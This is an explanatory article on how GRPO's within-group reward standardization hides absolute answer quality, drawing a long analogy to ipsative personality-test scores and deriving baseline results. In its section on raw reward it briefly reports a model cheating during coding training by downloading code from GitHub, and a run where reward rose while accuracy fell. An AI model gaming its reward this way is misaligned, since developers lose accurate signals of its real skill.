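# What Within-Group Reward Standardization Hides About Absolute Behavior Quality

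## How a group of answers becomes a training signal

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a reinforcement-learning method for language models. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and a reward function scores each one. Training then makes the answers that scored above their group's average more likely and those that scored below it less likely. The method comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), by Shao, Wang, Zhu and colleagues, who used it to raise a small model's accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems from 46.8% to 51.7%.

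Training scores each answer only relative to the others in its group, so it discards information about how good the group was overall. A group of four poor answers can receive the same scores as a group of four excellent ones. A model might therefore get worse on a fixed scale during training while these scores look the same as before.

### Prompts, answers and rewards

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. This repeats until the answer is complete. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to the actions available in a situation. A language model is a policy, with the prompt as the situation and the answer as the action. Because the tokens are drawn at random, the same model gives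 different answers to the same prompt, and GRPO depends on that variation.

A reward function turns an answer into a number, the raw reward. The simplest kind is an automatic checker. One example in Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, the documentation of an open-source implementation, extracts the final result from a solution and returns 1 if it matches the known result and 0 otherwise. Another example returns 1 if the text follows a required layout. Many tasks can't be checked this way, so developers may instead use a learned reward model, a neural network trained on pairs of answers to predict which one people prefer, or a judge model, a general-purpose language model instructed to grade the answer.

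The policy gradient uses the reward to update the model's parameters. For each answer the model writes, the training program computes which direction to move the parameters to make that answer more probable. It then multiplies this direction by a number called the advantage and takes a small step, which makes the answer more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

The raw reward makes a poor multiplier. In *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book on this kind of training, Verma (2026) points out that a score of 0.7 might be excellent on a very hard question and disappointing on an easy one. The program therefore needs a baseline, an estimate of the expected score. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the older method that GRPO is based on, gets its baseline from a critic, a second network that learns to predict the reward and is usually about as large as the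 model itself. Shao and colleagues removed the critic and used the group's average reward as the baseline.

### One training step

Take a math problem, a checker that returns 1 or 0, and a group of four answers.

1. The current model writes G answers to the prompt, here G = 4. The program stores the probability that the model gave to each token as it wrote. Shao and colleagues used G = 64; 8 and 16 are common choices.
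2. The checker scores the answers. Suppose the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 1.
3. The program computes the group's mean, 0.5, and its standard deviation, also 0.5, and converts each reward into a standardized advantage:

   Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

In a group of four answers, the two correct ones get an advantage of +1 and the two wrong ones get −1. Every token in an answer receives that answer's advantage. For each answer, the program takes the direction of parameter change that would make the answer more likely and multiplies it by the answer's advantage. It adds up the results and uses the sum to change the parameters. The changed model then writes the answers for the next batch of prompts.

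Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, write the core of step 4 as (1/G) · Σ Aᵢ · ∇ log π(yᵢ | x), where π(yᵢ | x) is the probability that the model gives to answer yᵢ on prompt x, and ∇ log π is the direction that raises it. The full objective has two more parts. For each token the program maximizes

min( ρ·A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A ) − β·KL

and averages the result over the tokens of an answer and then over the group.

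The first addition is clipping, which uses the ratio ρ of the token's current probability to the probability stored in step 1. Once ρ has moved far enough in the direction the advantage favors, typically about 20% from its starting value, the objective no longer rewards moving it further. Rane, Tyagi and Manry (2026) stress in *OR ELSE* that clipping does not strictly limit the size of a step or how far the model moves over many steps.

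The second addition, the KL penalty, discourages the model from moving away from a frozen reference model, usually the model before reinforcement learning. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and β sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty grows with distance whether the model has become better or worse.

Shao and colleagues set β, the weight on the penalty for drifting from the reference model, to 0.04. In the iterative version of their method, they also reset the reference to the current model at the start of each round, so the reference changed during training. Many later users omit the penalty and so have no reference at all. Hugging Face sets β to zero by default and calls omitting the penalty common practice.

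GRPO and its variants are widely used in 2026. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that DeepSeek trained separate expert models for areas such as mathematics, coding and agent tasks with GRPO, then merged them into one. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), the report on a model for science and engineering problems, describes a lighter variant that drops the KL penalty and the division by the standard deviation, so the advantage is the raw reward minus the group mean. The survey *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026) counts at least seven variants for image generators within a year. Z.ai, however, trained its earlier GLM models with GRPO but went back to PPO and a critic for GLM-5.2. According to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, its tasks ran so long that the team cut the attempts into pieces and could no longer average them easily.

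### Three groups with the same advantages

The effect of standardizing is easier to see with a reward function that can return any value between 0 and 1. Here are three possible groups of four answers.

| Raw rewards | Mean | Standard deviation | Standardized advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.112 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |
| 0.60, 0.70, 0.80, 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.112 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |
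| 0.500, 0.501, 0.502, 0.503 | 0.5015 | 0.00112 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |

(The standard deviation here averages the squared deviations over G, as Bay and Yearick do. Programs that divide by G − 1 get ±1.16 and ±0.39, again for all three groups.)

Training raises the probability of the first group's best answer, which scored 0.40, and lowers the probability of the second group's worst answer, which scored 0.60. The two multipliers are the same size. In the third group, a difference of 0.003 between the best and worst scores produces the same advantages as a difference of 0.3.

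The general rule is short. Replace every reward r in a group by a·r + c, where a is any positive number and c any number at all. If the old mean was m and the old standard deviation s, the new mean is a·m + c and the new standard deviation is a·s. The new advantage is therefore

(a·r + c − a·m − c) / (a·s) = (r − m) / s

which is the old one. The second group is the first with a = 1 and c = 0.5, and the third is the first with a = 0.01 and c = 0.499. Mean-centered advantages keep part of what standardizing removes. The constant c still cancels, but the factor a survives, so the outer advantages would be ±0.15 in the first two groups and ±0.0015 in the third.

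When all the rewards in a group are equal, their standard deviation is zero and the formula is undefined. Implementations therefore avoid dividing by zero, for instance by setting a small minimum for the divisor. When the standard deviation is above that minimum, the invariance is exact.

Standardizing sets every group's mean reward to 0 and its standard deviation to 1. In a large group, this preserves the order of the answers and the relative sizes of the gaps between their rewards. In a group of two, the size Rane and colleagues used in their experiments, it preserves only the order. By the formula in the table, the better answer gets +1 and the worse one gets −1, however far apart their rewards were.

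The values of a and c can differ from one group to the next, or from one training step to the next. Suppose the model's answers to a prompt earn the rewards in the second row early in training and those in the first row a thousand steps later. Each answer's reward has dropped by half a point, but the four advantages are exactly the same.

The designers subtract the group mean to remove the effect of the prompt's difficulty. All the answers in a group respond to the same prompt, so the subtraction works without estimating that difficulty, which Verma counts as an advantage over a critic that can estimate it wrongly. But the mean also depends on the model's current skill. A low mean can come from a hard prompt or a weak model, and subtracting it removes the effects of both.

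### What remains in the training log

The group mean drops out of the update, but the program computes it before subtracting it and can write it to a file. Hugging Face's trainer logs the average raw reward at each step, along with the spread of the rewards and the share of samples whose group all received the same reward.

The advantages average zero in every group by construction, so their mean stays flat whether the model is improving or getting worse. The training loss can be just as uninformative. In the forum thread *Huggingface trl GRPO loss is always zero*, a user posted a log with a loss of 0.0 next to an average reward of 1.686, the sum of 1.0 from a layout check and about 0.686 from a second reward. A reply worked out that the reported loss was only the KL term, since a divergence of about 0.00055 times a β of 0.04 gives 0.000022, very close to the final figure in the log. The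 model was still training. The advantages sum to zero, but in the gradient each one multiplies a different direction, and the sum of those products is generally not zero.

A developer who watches the raw reward can notice a decline and stop the run or return to an earlier version of the model. The update makes no such correction by itself. The logged average reward also depends on which prompts were in the batch, so a fall may only mean that the latest ones were harder. Scoring the same set of prompts at intervals avoids this problem.

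### Raw reward and absolute quality

Even a steady or rising raw reward does not prove that the answers are good. Absolute quality is how good the model's answers are on a scale that stays fixed across prompts and training steps, and reward functions vary in how well they measure it. Verma mentions a run in which the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. The Decoder reported that GLM-5.2 cheated during training on coding tasks by downloading code from GitHub. In such cases the raw reward rises for reasons that have little to do with the skill the developers wanted. Keeping the group mean in the update would not have helped, because the mean itself mismeasured quality.

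Scores from a learned reward model may also lack a calibrated zero point. Rane and colleagues note that this is true of their reward model because it learned from differences between pairs of answers, so they read its scores only as comparisons. Shao and colleagues argue that GRPO suits reward models because it compares only answers to the same question, and reward models typically learn from such comparisons.

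This argument is fair against comparing scores on different prompts, but weaker against comparing scores on the same prompt at two points in training. If the reward model stays the same, answers from step 100 and step 1,000 are two answers to one question, which is the kind of pair the model was trained to compare, so a lower average at the later step is some evidence of decline. The comparison is simpler with an automatic checker, because the mean of a group of ones and zeros is the share of correct answers. When developers retrain the reward model during training, as Shao and colleagues did in their iterative version, its scale changes, and scores from before and after can't be compared directly.

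A fall in absolute quality can go undetected in two ways. The reward function may fail to detect it, which is a problem for every method that trains on rewards. Or the reward function may detect it, but standardization then removes it from the advantages, which is a problem particular to GRPO and its relatives. Here, "drift" means any change in absolute quality over training, up or down, that the advantages do not reflect.

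The algebra proves that drift can go unnoticed, but leaves open whether the drift is harmful or even tends downward. Training that favors the better answers in each group may well raise the quality of the whole group over time, although no advantage reflects the rise. The question is when this happens, and when a model instead gets worse on a fixed scale while its best answers still look good beside its others.

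## What psychologists learned about scores that compare a person only with themselves

Some personality questionnaires produce scores that show which of a person's traits are strongest and weakest, but not how strong any of them is. Standardized advantages have the same limitation. Psychologists have studied the questionnaire scores since the 1940s, and have worked out what information they lose and which extra information makes up for the loss.

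### Forced-choice questionnaires

Most questionnaires ask people to rate statements one at a time, on a scale such as "totally disagree" to "totally agree". Some people agree with nearly everything, and others avoid the ends of the scale. Job applicants also have a reason to flatter themselves. *Study Protocol on Intentional Distortion in Personality Assessment* (Van Geert, Orhon and colleagues, 2016) cites an estimate that about 30% of applicants distort their answers on purpose.

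In a forced-choice questionnaire, respondents compare statements with each other. *How IRT Can Solve Problems of Ipsative Data in Forced-Choice Questionnaires* (Brown and Maydeu-Olivares, 2012) gives an example block of four statements about relaxing easily, taking care over details, enjoying work with others and having high personal standards. Each statement belongs to a different trait. The respondent picks the statement that is most like them and the one that is least like them. Traditional scoring gives 2 points to the trait for the "most like" statement, 0 to the trait for the "least like" statement, and 1 to each of the other two traits.

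Every block therefore adds four points to the total, whatever the respondent picks. The Customer Contact Styles Questionnaire, a workplace test, has 32 blocks of four statements and covers 16 traits. Under this scoring, everyone who completes it gets 128 points in total. The answers affect only how those points are divided among the traits, so nobody can score high on all of them or low on all of them.

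### Ipsative, normative and ipsatized scores

The psychologist Raymond Cattell introduced the word "ipsative" in 1944, from the Latin *ipse*, "himself". An ipsative score has meaning only relative to the same person's other scores, whereas normative scores let a tester compare different people. Clemans (1966), in *An Analytical and Empirical Examination of Some Properties of Ipsative Measures*, used a more mathematical definition that Paul Horst had suggested, under which a set of scores is ipsative if every person's scores add up to the same total.

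Forced-choice answers are relative from the start. A researcher can also make absolute ratings relative by subtracting each person's own average from their ratings, which produces ipsatized scores. Here are two people's ratings of themselves on a scale from 0 to 10.

| | Sociability | Diligence | Calmness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person A, ratings | 9 | 8 | 7 | 8 |
| Person B, ratings | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
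| Person A, ipsatized | +1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Person B, ipsatized | +1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

The two profiles are identical after the subtraction, although B's strongest trait is far below A's weakest. Gordon Allport and Philip Vernon warned about this in the manual for their test of personal values, years before Cattell coined the term. As Clemans quotes them, the highest value of an apathetic person may be less intense than the lowest value of someone who cares strongly about everything.

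Clemans also made up an example in which ten graduate students took four measures and all got the same score on one of them. After he put the measures on a common scale and ipsatized them, that measure varied more than any other. The student with the highest overall level got 14.5 on it and the student with the lowest got 35.0, so the same ability looked like a weakness in the stronger student and a strength in the weaker one. On another measure, a student who had outscored a second student by 600 to 500 before the conversion trailed by 23.5 to 29.2 after it.

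Brown and Maydeu-Olivares retell a related point from Hicks (1970). A group of scientists may average low on an aesthetic scale only because they average very high on a theoretical scale, so the low score doesn't show that scientists care less about beauty than other people do. In *Traditional scores versus IRT estimates on forced-choice tests*, Hontangas summarizes the usual advice that ipsative scores may help a counselor discuss a client's strengths and weaknesses, but that employers should not use them to choose between applicants.

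### What follows from a constant total

Write y₁, y₂, …, yₖ for a person's scores on k scales, and T for their total, which is the same for everyone. Covariance measures how far two quantities rise and fall together across people, and nothing covaries with a constant. For any scale i, then,

cov(yᵢ, y₁) + cov(yᵢ, y₂) + … + cov(yᵢ, yₖ) = cov(yᵢ, T) = 0

One term in this sum is the covariance of yᵢ with itself, which is its variance and can't be negative. The other k − 1 terms have to cancel it. If all the scales have the same variance, the average correlation between two different scales is therefore

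−1/(k − 1)

This is −0.5 for three scales and about −0.03 for thirty. Clemans proved that every pair of scales has exactly this correlation when the original traits were either unrelated or all related to the same degree. Three traits end up correlating at −0.5 whether they originally correlated at 0.8 or not at all, so researchers can't use such data to find out how the traits are related.

The same argument applies to anything measured outside the questionnaire, such as job performance. Call it z. Then

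cov(y₁, z) + cov(y₂, z) + … + cov(yₖ, z) = cov(T, z) = 0

Ipsative personality tests compare a person only with themselves. If some traits on such a test go with better performance, others must appear to go with worse performance, even when every trait helps. Johnson, Wood and Blinkhorn criticized the tests for this in their 1988 paper *Spuriouser and Spuriouser*.

Clemans showed the effect with data from 129 students at the University of Washington. He had six test scores and a two-year grade average for each student.

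| Test | Correlation with grades, raw score | Covariance with grades, ipsatized | Correlation with grades, ipsatized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 0.487 | 0.163 | 0.228 |
| Mechanical knowledge | −0.018 | −0.342 | −0.369 |
| Spelling | 0.328 | 0.004 | 0.005 |
| Mathematics | 0.309 | −0.015 | −0.024 |
| Social studies | 0.529 | 0.205 | 0.320 |
| Quantitative aptitude | 0.309 | −0.015 | −0.023 |

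The raw tests were on a standard scale, so each covariance in the middle column is the raw correlation minus 0.324, the average of all six raw correlations. Mechanical knowledge had almost nothing to do with grades, but after ipsatizing it seemed to predict bad ones. Mathematics had been a useful predictor of grades, but ipsatizing made it useless.

The best weighted combination of the six raw scores correlated with grades at 0.591. The best combination of the ipsatized scores correlated at only 0.470, lower than the vocabulary test or the social studies test alone. Clemans proved that ipsatizing always lowers this correlation unless the weights in the best raw combination add up to zero. If they do, raising all of a student's scores by the same amount doesn't change the prediction, so the student's overall level is irrelevant. Grades do depend on the overall level, which the subtraction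 had removed.

Reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people, is hard to estimate from these scores. The usual statistics measure how consistently a person responds to statements about the same trait. In a forced-choice test, a person may choose the diligence statement in one block but not in the next, because another statement there describes them better. A perfectly consistent person then looks inconsistent. The statistics also assume that errors are independent, but errors within a block depend on one another. Psychologists disagree about the direction of the distortion. According to Brown and Maydeu-Olivares, Baron argued in 1996 that the standard coefficient comes out too low in tests with many scales, while Johnson and colleagues thought reliabilities came out too high.

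### Adding more scales

Defenders of ipsative tests answered that the problem shrinks as the number of traits grows. In *Can High-Dimensional Questionnaires Resolve the Ipsativity Issue of Forced-Choice Response Formats?*, Schulte, Holling and Bürkner (2020) explain why, using the example of a person who is extremely high on one trait and slightly less high on a second. If the test covers only those two traits, the person always chooses the first, so the second gets the lowest possible score. If it covers thirty, the person chooses the second trait over most of the others, and its score is closer to the truth.

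For ipsatized scores, the size of the effect follows from a short calculation. If k traits have equal variances and any two of them correlate at ρ, then the correlation between a person's original score on a trait and the ipsatized one is

√( (1 − ρ) · (k − 1)/k )

With unrelated traits, the formula gives 0.96 for 12 scales and 0.98 for 30, the same values that Schulte and colleagues report from an earlier simulation. With traits that correlate at 0.3, the simulation produced 0.81 and 0.82, almost exactly as the formula predicts. Adding scales moves the second factor toward 1 but doesn't change the first. When traits tend to be high or low together, a person's average contains real information, and adding scales doesn't recover that information once the average has been subtracted.

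### Modeling the comparison

A different remedy keeps the forced choices and replaces the scoring. In 1927 Louis Thurstone proposed that each option in a choice has a psychological value for the person choosing, and that the person picks the option with the higher value. Brown and Maydeu-Olivares built a statistical model on this idea, the Thurstonian item response model. It assumes that a statement's value rises or falls with the trait behind it, plus some random variation. The probability that a person prefers statement i, which belongs to trait a, to statement j, which belongs to trait b, is

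Φ( (−γ + λᵢηₐ − λⱼη_b) / √(ψᵢ² + ψⱼ²) )

Here ηₐ and η_b are the person's levels on the two traits. The loadings λᵢ and λⱼ measure how strongly each statement reflects its trait, γ adjusts for one statement being more popular than the other, and ψᵢ² and ψⱼ² are the variances of the random parts. The cumulative normal distribution, Φ, converts the result into a probability. A program estimates the loadings from many people's choices, then finds the trait levels that best explain each person's choices.

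The formula also shows when absolute levels can be recovered. If both of a person's traits rise by the same amount c, the numerator changes by c·(λᵢ − λⱼ). When the loadings are equal, the numerator stays the same, so the choice reveals only the difference between the traits. But if agreement with statement j indicates less of its trait, as with "I worry about things" in a test of emotional stability, λⱼ is negative. The two terms then add instead of canceling, and the choice depends on the overall level.

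Brown and Maydeu-Olivares tested the model in 2011, and *Integration of the Forced-Choice Questionnaire and the Likert Scale* (Xiao, Liu and Li, 2017) summarizes the conditions under which it worked. If about half of the comparisons are between statements whose loadings have opposite signs, the model recovers people's trait levels even with few traits. If all the loadings are positive, the test needs many traits that are not strongly correlated with each other. More statements per trait help in either case.

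However, the pairs with opposite signs, which reveal a person's level, are also the easiest to fake, and psychologists adopted forced choice largely to prevent faking. Jansen and Schulze (2023), in *Linear Factor Analytic Thurstonian Forced-Choice Models*, discuss a published block whose options are having difficulty imagining things, liking to talk to strangers, and worrying. An applicant who wants the job will say that talking to strangers is most like them, whether or not it is true.

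Schulte and colleagues tested both remedies, more scales and the Thurstonian model, on simulated people whose true trait levels they knew. They compared 384 conditions, varying the scoring method, the number of traits (5 to 30), the number of people (100 to 1,000), the signs and sizes of the loadings, and the correlations between traits. Earlier simulations had used loadings between 0.65 and 0.95. Schulte and colleagues also tried lower ones, averaging 0.5, taken from a widely used personality questionnaire.

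Under realistic conditions with same-sign statements, reliability stayed below 0.80, which the researchers consider too low for decisions about individuals. Even with 30 traits and 1,000 people, the typical error was 0.46 standard deviations for Thurstonian scores and 0.67 for traditional scores. For an average person, the Thurstonian error gives a 95% interval that covers 63% of the population.

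They also compared each person's true average across all traits with the estimated average, which is the most direct test of whether a method recovers the overall level. Traditional scoring of same-sign statements gave everyone the same average, so no correlation could be calculated. The Thurstonian scores did better when the traits were correlated, because the model then uses a person's level on one trait as evidence about the others. But the correlation never rose above 0.85, so the scores were still partly ipsative.

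Results from real respondents are harder to judge because nobody knows their true levels. *The Motivational Value Systems Questionnaire (MVSQ)* (Merk, Schlotz and Falter, 2017) fitted a Thurstonian model to the answers of 1,217 professionals and students and concluded that the scores were largely free of ipsative restrictions. But the questionnaire has only seven scales, and the statements within each block all have the same sign, a kind of design that did poorly in the simulations.

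Scores can also depend on which statements share a block. Jansen and Schulze reanalyzed data from people who had compared 15 adjectives describing conscientiousness in every possible pair. They tried three arbitrary ways of dividing the adjectives into five blocks of three, and scored the data as if the test had consisted of only those blocks. The resulting scores correlated with those from the full set of comparisons at 0.91, 0.87 and −0.42, so with one grouping, people who scored high in the full set tended to score low.

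### Adding a few absolute ratings

Xiao and colleagues tried a more direct remedy. They replaced some of the forced-choice pairs with ordinary rating items, in which a person rates one statement on a five-point scale, and fitted a single model to both kinds of answer. They simulated 2,000 people, with 100 repetitions of each design. The reliabilities below are for tests without any opposite-sign pairs.

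| Test | No rating items | 20% | 40% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 traits, 10 questions | 0.238 | 0.477 | 0.586 | 0.619 |
| 2 traits, 20 questions | 0.266 | 0.616 | 0.746 | 0.797 |
| 5 traits, 25 questions | 0.550 | 0.559 | 0.611 | 0.659 |
| 5 traits, 50 questions | 0.634 | 0.699 | 0.760 | 0.799 |

In the 20-question test of two traits, 20% means four rating items, two for each trait, and these more than doubled the reliability. Doubling the length of the test without adding ratings had raised reliability only from 0.238 to 0.266, because more comparisons of the same kind add information about differences but hardly any about levels. The first few ratings helped most, and the gains were smaller in tests of more traits, where the additional traits already supplied some of the missing information.

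The simulated people rated themselves honestly, though, and real applicants may not. Xiao and colleagues therefore advise using rating items only for statements that don't make a person look good or bad.

### The case for forced choice

Forced choice has survived these criticisms because it removes errors that ratings contain. Schulte and colleagues report that a 2019 meta-analysis by Cao and Drasgow found that it strongly reduces faking on personality tests in high-stakes settings. It also helps when managers rate their staff, since a manager who likes an employee tends to rate everything about them highly. Brown and Maydeu-Olivares cite a 2007 study by Bartram in which forced-choice ratings of behavior at work correlated up to 50% more strongly with related personal attributes than ordinary ratings did. *Development of a Forced-Choice Personality Inventory via Thurstonian Item Response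 Theory (TIRT)* (Tsaousis and Al-Owidha, 2024) describes an experiment in which a forced-choice test predicted harmful behavior at work whether or not people had been told to answer honestly, while a conventional test predicted it only when they had.

The evidence on predicting job performance is mixed. Schulte and colleagues review studies that compared Thurstonian scores with ordinary ratings, and most found that the Thurstonian scores were equally valid or slightly less so. Nearly all of these studies took place where people had little reason to fake, so they could not show the main advantage of forced choice, which is resistance to faking. In a 2019 study by Fisher, Robie and colleagues, Thurstonian scores had an average correlation of 0.00 with job performance, while traditional ipsative scores from the same questionnaire reached 0.38. Ipsative scores can evidently be useful in practice,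 but such a correlation is hard to interpret because everyone's scores add up to the same total. It may reflect a high level on the relevant traits or a low level on the others.

### From people to groups of answers

In GRPO, the group corresponds to the person, and its answers correspond to the scales. The raw rewards correspond to ratings on an absolute scale, and the group mean to the person's overall level. Mean-centered advantages are ipsatized scores in the strict sense. Standardized advantages are also divided by the group's standard deviation, which gives every group the same spread.

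The advantages of the G answers in a group add up to zero, so the algebra of the constant total applies. If we number the answers in the order the model wrote them, the advantages at any two positions correlate across many groups at −1/(G − 1) on average. That is −1 for groups of two, −0.33 for groups of four and −0.14 for groups of eight, whatever the quality of the answers.

The result about outside criteria is stronger for advantages. If z is any quantity with one value per group, such as the training step or the model's score on a fixed test at that step, its covariances with the G advantages sum to zero. In a questionnaire, such covariances can still differ between scales, as they did for Clemans's students. But the model draws all the answers in a group in the same way, so the covariance must be the same at every position, and therefore zero. This means that even the advantages at a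 single position show no trend over training.

When individual answers are graded for quality, the better answers in a group get higher advantages if the reward function works, and training uses this information.

The formula for ipsatized scores carries over too, with G in place of k. Now ρ is the share of the variation in raw rewards that comes from differences between groups, whether due to prompt difficulty or the model's current skill. If ρ is one half, the correlation between an answer's raw reward and its mean-centered advantage is 0.66 for groups of 8 and 0.70 for groups of 64, and it can't exceed 0.71 however large the group. Sampling more answers improves the estimate of the group mean, but the program still subtracts that mean.

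Clemans's constant measure also has a counterpart in within-group reward standardization, where the same raw reward gets a positive advantage if the group's mean reward is lower and a negative one if the mean is higher.

Within-group standardization also shares the benefits of these scores. If a judge model grades every answer to a prompt too high by the same amount, subtracting the group's mean removes the error, much as forced choice removes a person's habit of agreeing with everything. If the judge spreads its grades too widely on some prompts, dividing by the group's standard deviation corrects for that.

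### Where the comparison breaks down

A forced-choice questionnaire never collects absolute levels, so psychologists need elaborate models to estimate them. GRPO usually starts with absolute rewards and then makes them relative. The group mean is available at every step, so a developer can put it back into the update or compare it with an anchor, a reference point from outside the group. Training in which a judge only ranks the answers against each other is the closest match to a forced-choice test. Xiao and colleagues' rating items resemble an anchor because they add a little absolute information to many comparisons. But their 20% figure concerns the estimation of fixed traits, so it doesn't show how much absolute information a model in training would need.

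The scales of a questionnaire also measure different things. Clemans insisted on standardizing them before ipsatizing, since an average of exam points and grade points would be meaningless. The rewards in a group are already in the same units, because one reward function scores all the answers to a single prompt.

The largest difference is that GRPO changes the model after each comparison, whereas scoring a questionnaire doesn't change the person's traits. In training, an answer that earns 0.6 may beat one that earns 0.4, and the model becomes more likely to write answers like the first. Later groups may then average close to 0.6, and an answer has to earn more, perhaps 0.7, to stand out. The relative scores don't show the absolute level of reward, but the same reward function scores every answer, so the improvements can add up. The psychometric results describe what relative scores can reveal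 about a person whose traits stay fixed, and they don't predict what level of reward a model will reach after thousands of updates based on such scores.

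## Why subtracting the group average does not by itself lower quality

Training on mean-centered advantages should still raise the average raw reward, even though they carry no information about how good a group was. A standard result about policy gradients is that subtracting the same number from the reward of every possible answer leaves the average update unchanged. Subtracting the group mean has almost the same effect. This is the strongest reason to doubt that relative scoring makes a model worse, but the result depends on several conditions, and real training runs rarely meet all of them.

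### Why a baseline cancels out

Let J be the expected reward on a prompt x, which is the average raw reward the model would earn if it answered x a very large number of times:

J = Σ π(y | x) · r(y)

The sum runs over all possible answers y. Training changes the probabilities but not the rewards, so the direction that raises J fastest is

∇J = Σ r(y) · ∇π(y | x) = Σ π(y | x) · r(y) · ∇ log π(y | x)

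The second step works because ∇ log π equals ∇π divided by π. The result is an average over the model's own answers, so a program can estimate ∇J by sampling answers, multiplying ∇ log π for each one by its raw reward, and averaging the products.

Now subtract a baseline b from every reward. The average update changes by

−b · Σ π(y | x) · ∇ log π(y | x) = −b · Σ ∇π(y | x) = −b · ∇1 = 0

The probabilities of all the answers add up to 1 whatever the parameters are, so the gradient of their sum is zero. The proof works for any b that does not depend on the answer in question. For example, b can be zero, a critic's prediction for the prompt, or a number computed from other answers.

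Developers use a baseline to make updates less noisy, but it can also make them noisier. *ABC* (2026) gives an example with two possible answers, with rewards of 0 and 1. If the model picks the better answer half the time, subtracting the exact expected reward removes all the noise. If it picks the better answer 90% of the time, the same subtraction makes the variance of the update 64 times larger. The average update is the same with or without the baseline.

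### From the group mean to the leave-one-out mean

For each answer, the leave-one-out baseline is the average reward of the other G − 1 answers in the group. The model writes the answers independently, so this baseline does not depend on the answer being scored, and the proof applies to it. The proof does not apply directly to the group mean, which includes that answer's reward.

Call the leave-one-out baseline bᵢ. The rewards in the group add up to rᵢ + (G − 1)·bᵢ, and the mean is this total divided by G. Therefore

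rᵢ − mean = rᵢ − (rᵢ + (G − 1)·bᵢ)/G = (G − 1)/G · (rᵢ − bᵢ)

If four answers earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1, the leave-one-out baseline for the first answer is 1/3, the average of the other three rewards, and its advantage is 2/3. Subtracting the group average of 1/2 instead gives an advantage of 1/2, which is 3/4 as large. The ratio is the same for every answer in the group, so subtracting the group average shortens the update without changing its direction. Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, call the two methods practically equivalent because a slightly higher learning rate makes up the difference.

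The average mean-centered update is thus (G − 1)/G times ∇J. A small step of size η in that direction changes the expected reward by about η · (G − 1)/G · ‖∇J‖², which can't be negative. The expected reward therefore drifts upward, but the advantages don't reflect the change because they add up to zero at every step.

Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, trained models to predict the probability of a yes-or-no outcome and measured the typical gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. Mean-centering produced poorly calibrated predictions only when the advantages were also divided by the standard deviation. On simulated data, the gap was 0.002 with mean-centered advantages, 0.002 with leave-one-out advantages and 0.005 with PPO and its critic. For a language model that predicted the results of gene experiments, the gaps were 0.036, 0.040 and 0.038, in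 the same order.

*Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does not contradict this, because its result concerns only groups with both correct and incorrect answers. Suppose a model solves a problem 10% of the time and the group size is 8. About 43% of groups are then unanimous, nearly always because every answer is wrong. In the remaining groups, the average share of correct answers is 17.6%, so the baseline is too high and correct answers get too little credit. In the unanimous groups, the baseline is usually 0, which is too low. The errors cancel across all groups, as Yang and colleagues state.

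### One prompt with three possible answers

Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2025) object in *CoRPO* that relative scoring can give a failed answer a positive advantage merely because the others were worse. A small example shows that this can happen while the expected reward rises.

Suppose that a model can give only three answers to a prompt: a bad failure, a less bad failure and a correct answer. Each has a logit θᵢ, an adjustable number, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities, pᵢ = exp(θᵢ) / Σ exp(θⱼ). For such a model, the gradient of the expected reward with respect to each logit is

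∂J/∂θᵢ = pᵢ · (rᵢ − J)

With the probabilities below, the expected reward is 0.90 × (−1) + 0.09 × (−0.7) + 0.01 × 1 = −0.953.

| Answer | Raw reward | Probability | Reward minus J | Gradient on the logit | Probability after a step of size 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad failure | −1 | 0.90 | −0.047 | −0.042 | 0.894 |
| Less bad failure | −0.7 | 0.09 | +0.253 | +0.023 | 0.095 |
| Correct | +1 | 0.01 | +1.953 | +0.020 | 0.011 |

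The less bad failure gains more probability than the correct answer because the model writes it nine times as often, even though its advantage is almost eight times smaller. The expected reward still rises, from −0.953 to about −0.950, because most of the probability that moves comes from the worst answer.

This does not depend on using groups. A critic that had learned the expected reward exactly would subtract −0.953 and produce the advantages in the fourth column, with the same signs. A group of eight would give 7/8 of that gradient on average.

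Even a fixed baseline of zero, which gives every failure a negative advantage, produces the same average update. Whenever the model writes the less bad failure, that answer's logit falls by 0.7 × 0.91 = 0.637. But whenever the model writes the bad failure, lowering that answer's probability raises the less bad one's logit by 0.09, and this happens ten times as often. The correct answer has a small effect in the other direction. The average is

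0.09 × (−0.637) + 0.90 × 0.09 − 0.01 × 0.09 = +0.023

Once the expected reward rises above −0.7, the less bad failure is below average and training makes it less likely.

Until then, however, the correct answer can become less likely. Suppose the probabilities have reached 0.099, 0.900 and 0.001. The next step of size 1 raises the expected reward from −0.728 to −0.727, but the probability of the correct answer falls from 0.00100 to 0.00098. This happens because the reward function gives partial credit for a less bad failure, and an exact critic would produce the same decline.

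### What the argument assumes

The argument that the expected reward rises rests on five conditions:

- The reward of each answer depends only on that answer.
- The current model wrote the answers.
- The steps are small.
- The program does not divide by the group's standard deviation.
- The reward function measures what the developers want.

Some reward functions break the first condition by comparing an answer with the rest of its group, for example to encourage variety. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) proves that subtracting the group mean then changes what the model learns to maximize. Dividing by the standard deviation also changes the objective. Bay and Yearick identify it as the only step in computing GRPO's advantages that does so when rewards don't compare answers within the group. If the reward function is wrong, the proof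 still holds, but it guarantees progress on the wrong quantity, as in the run from Verma's book where accuracy fell.

### Answers from a slightly different model

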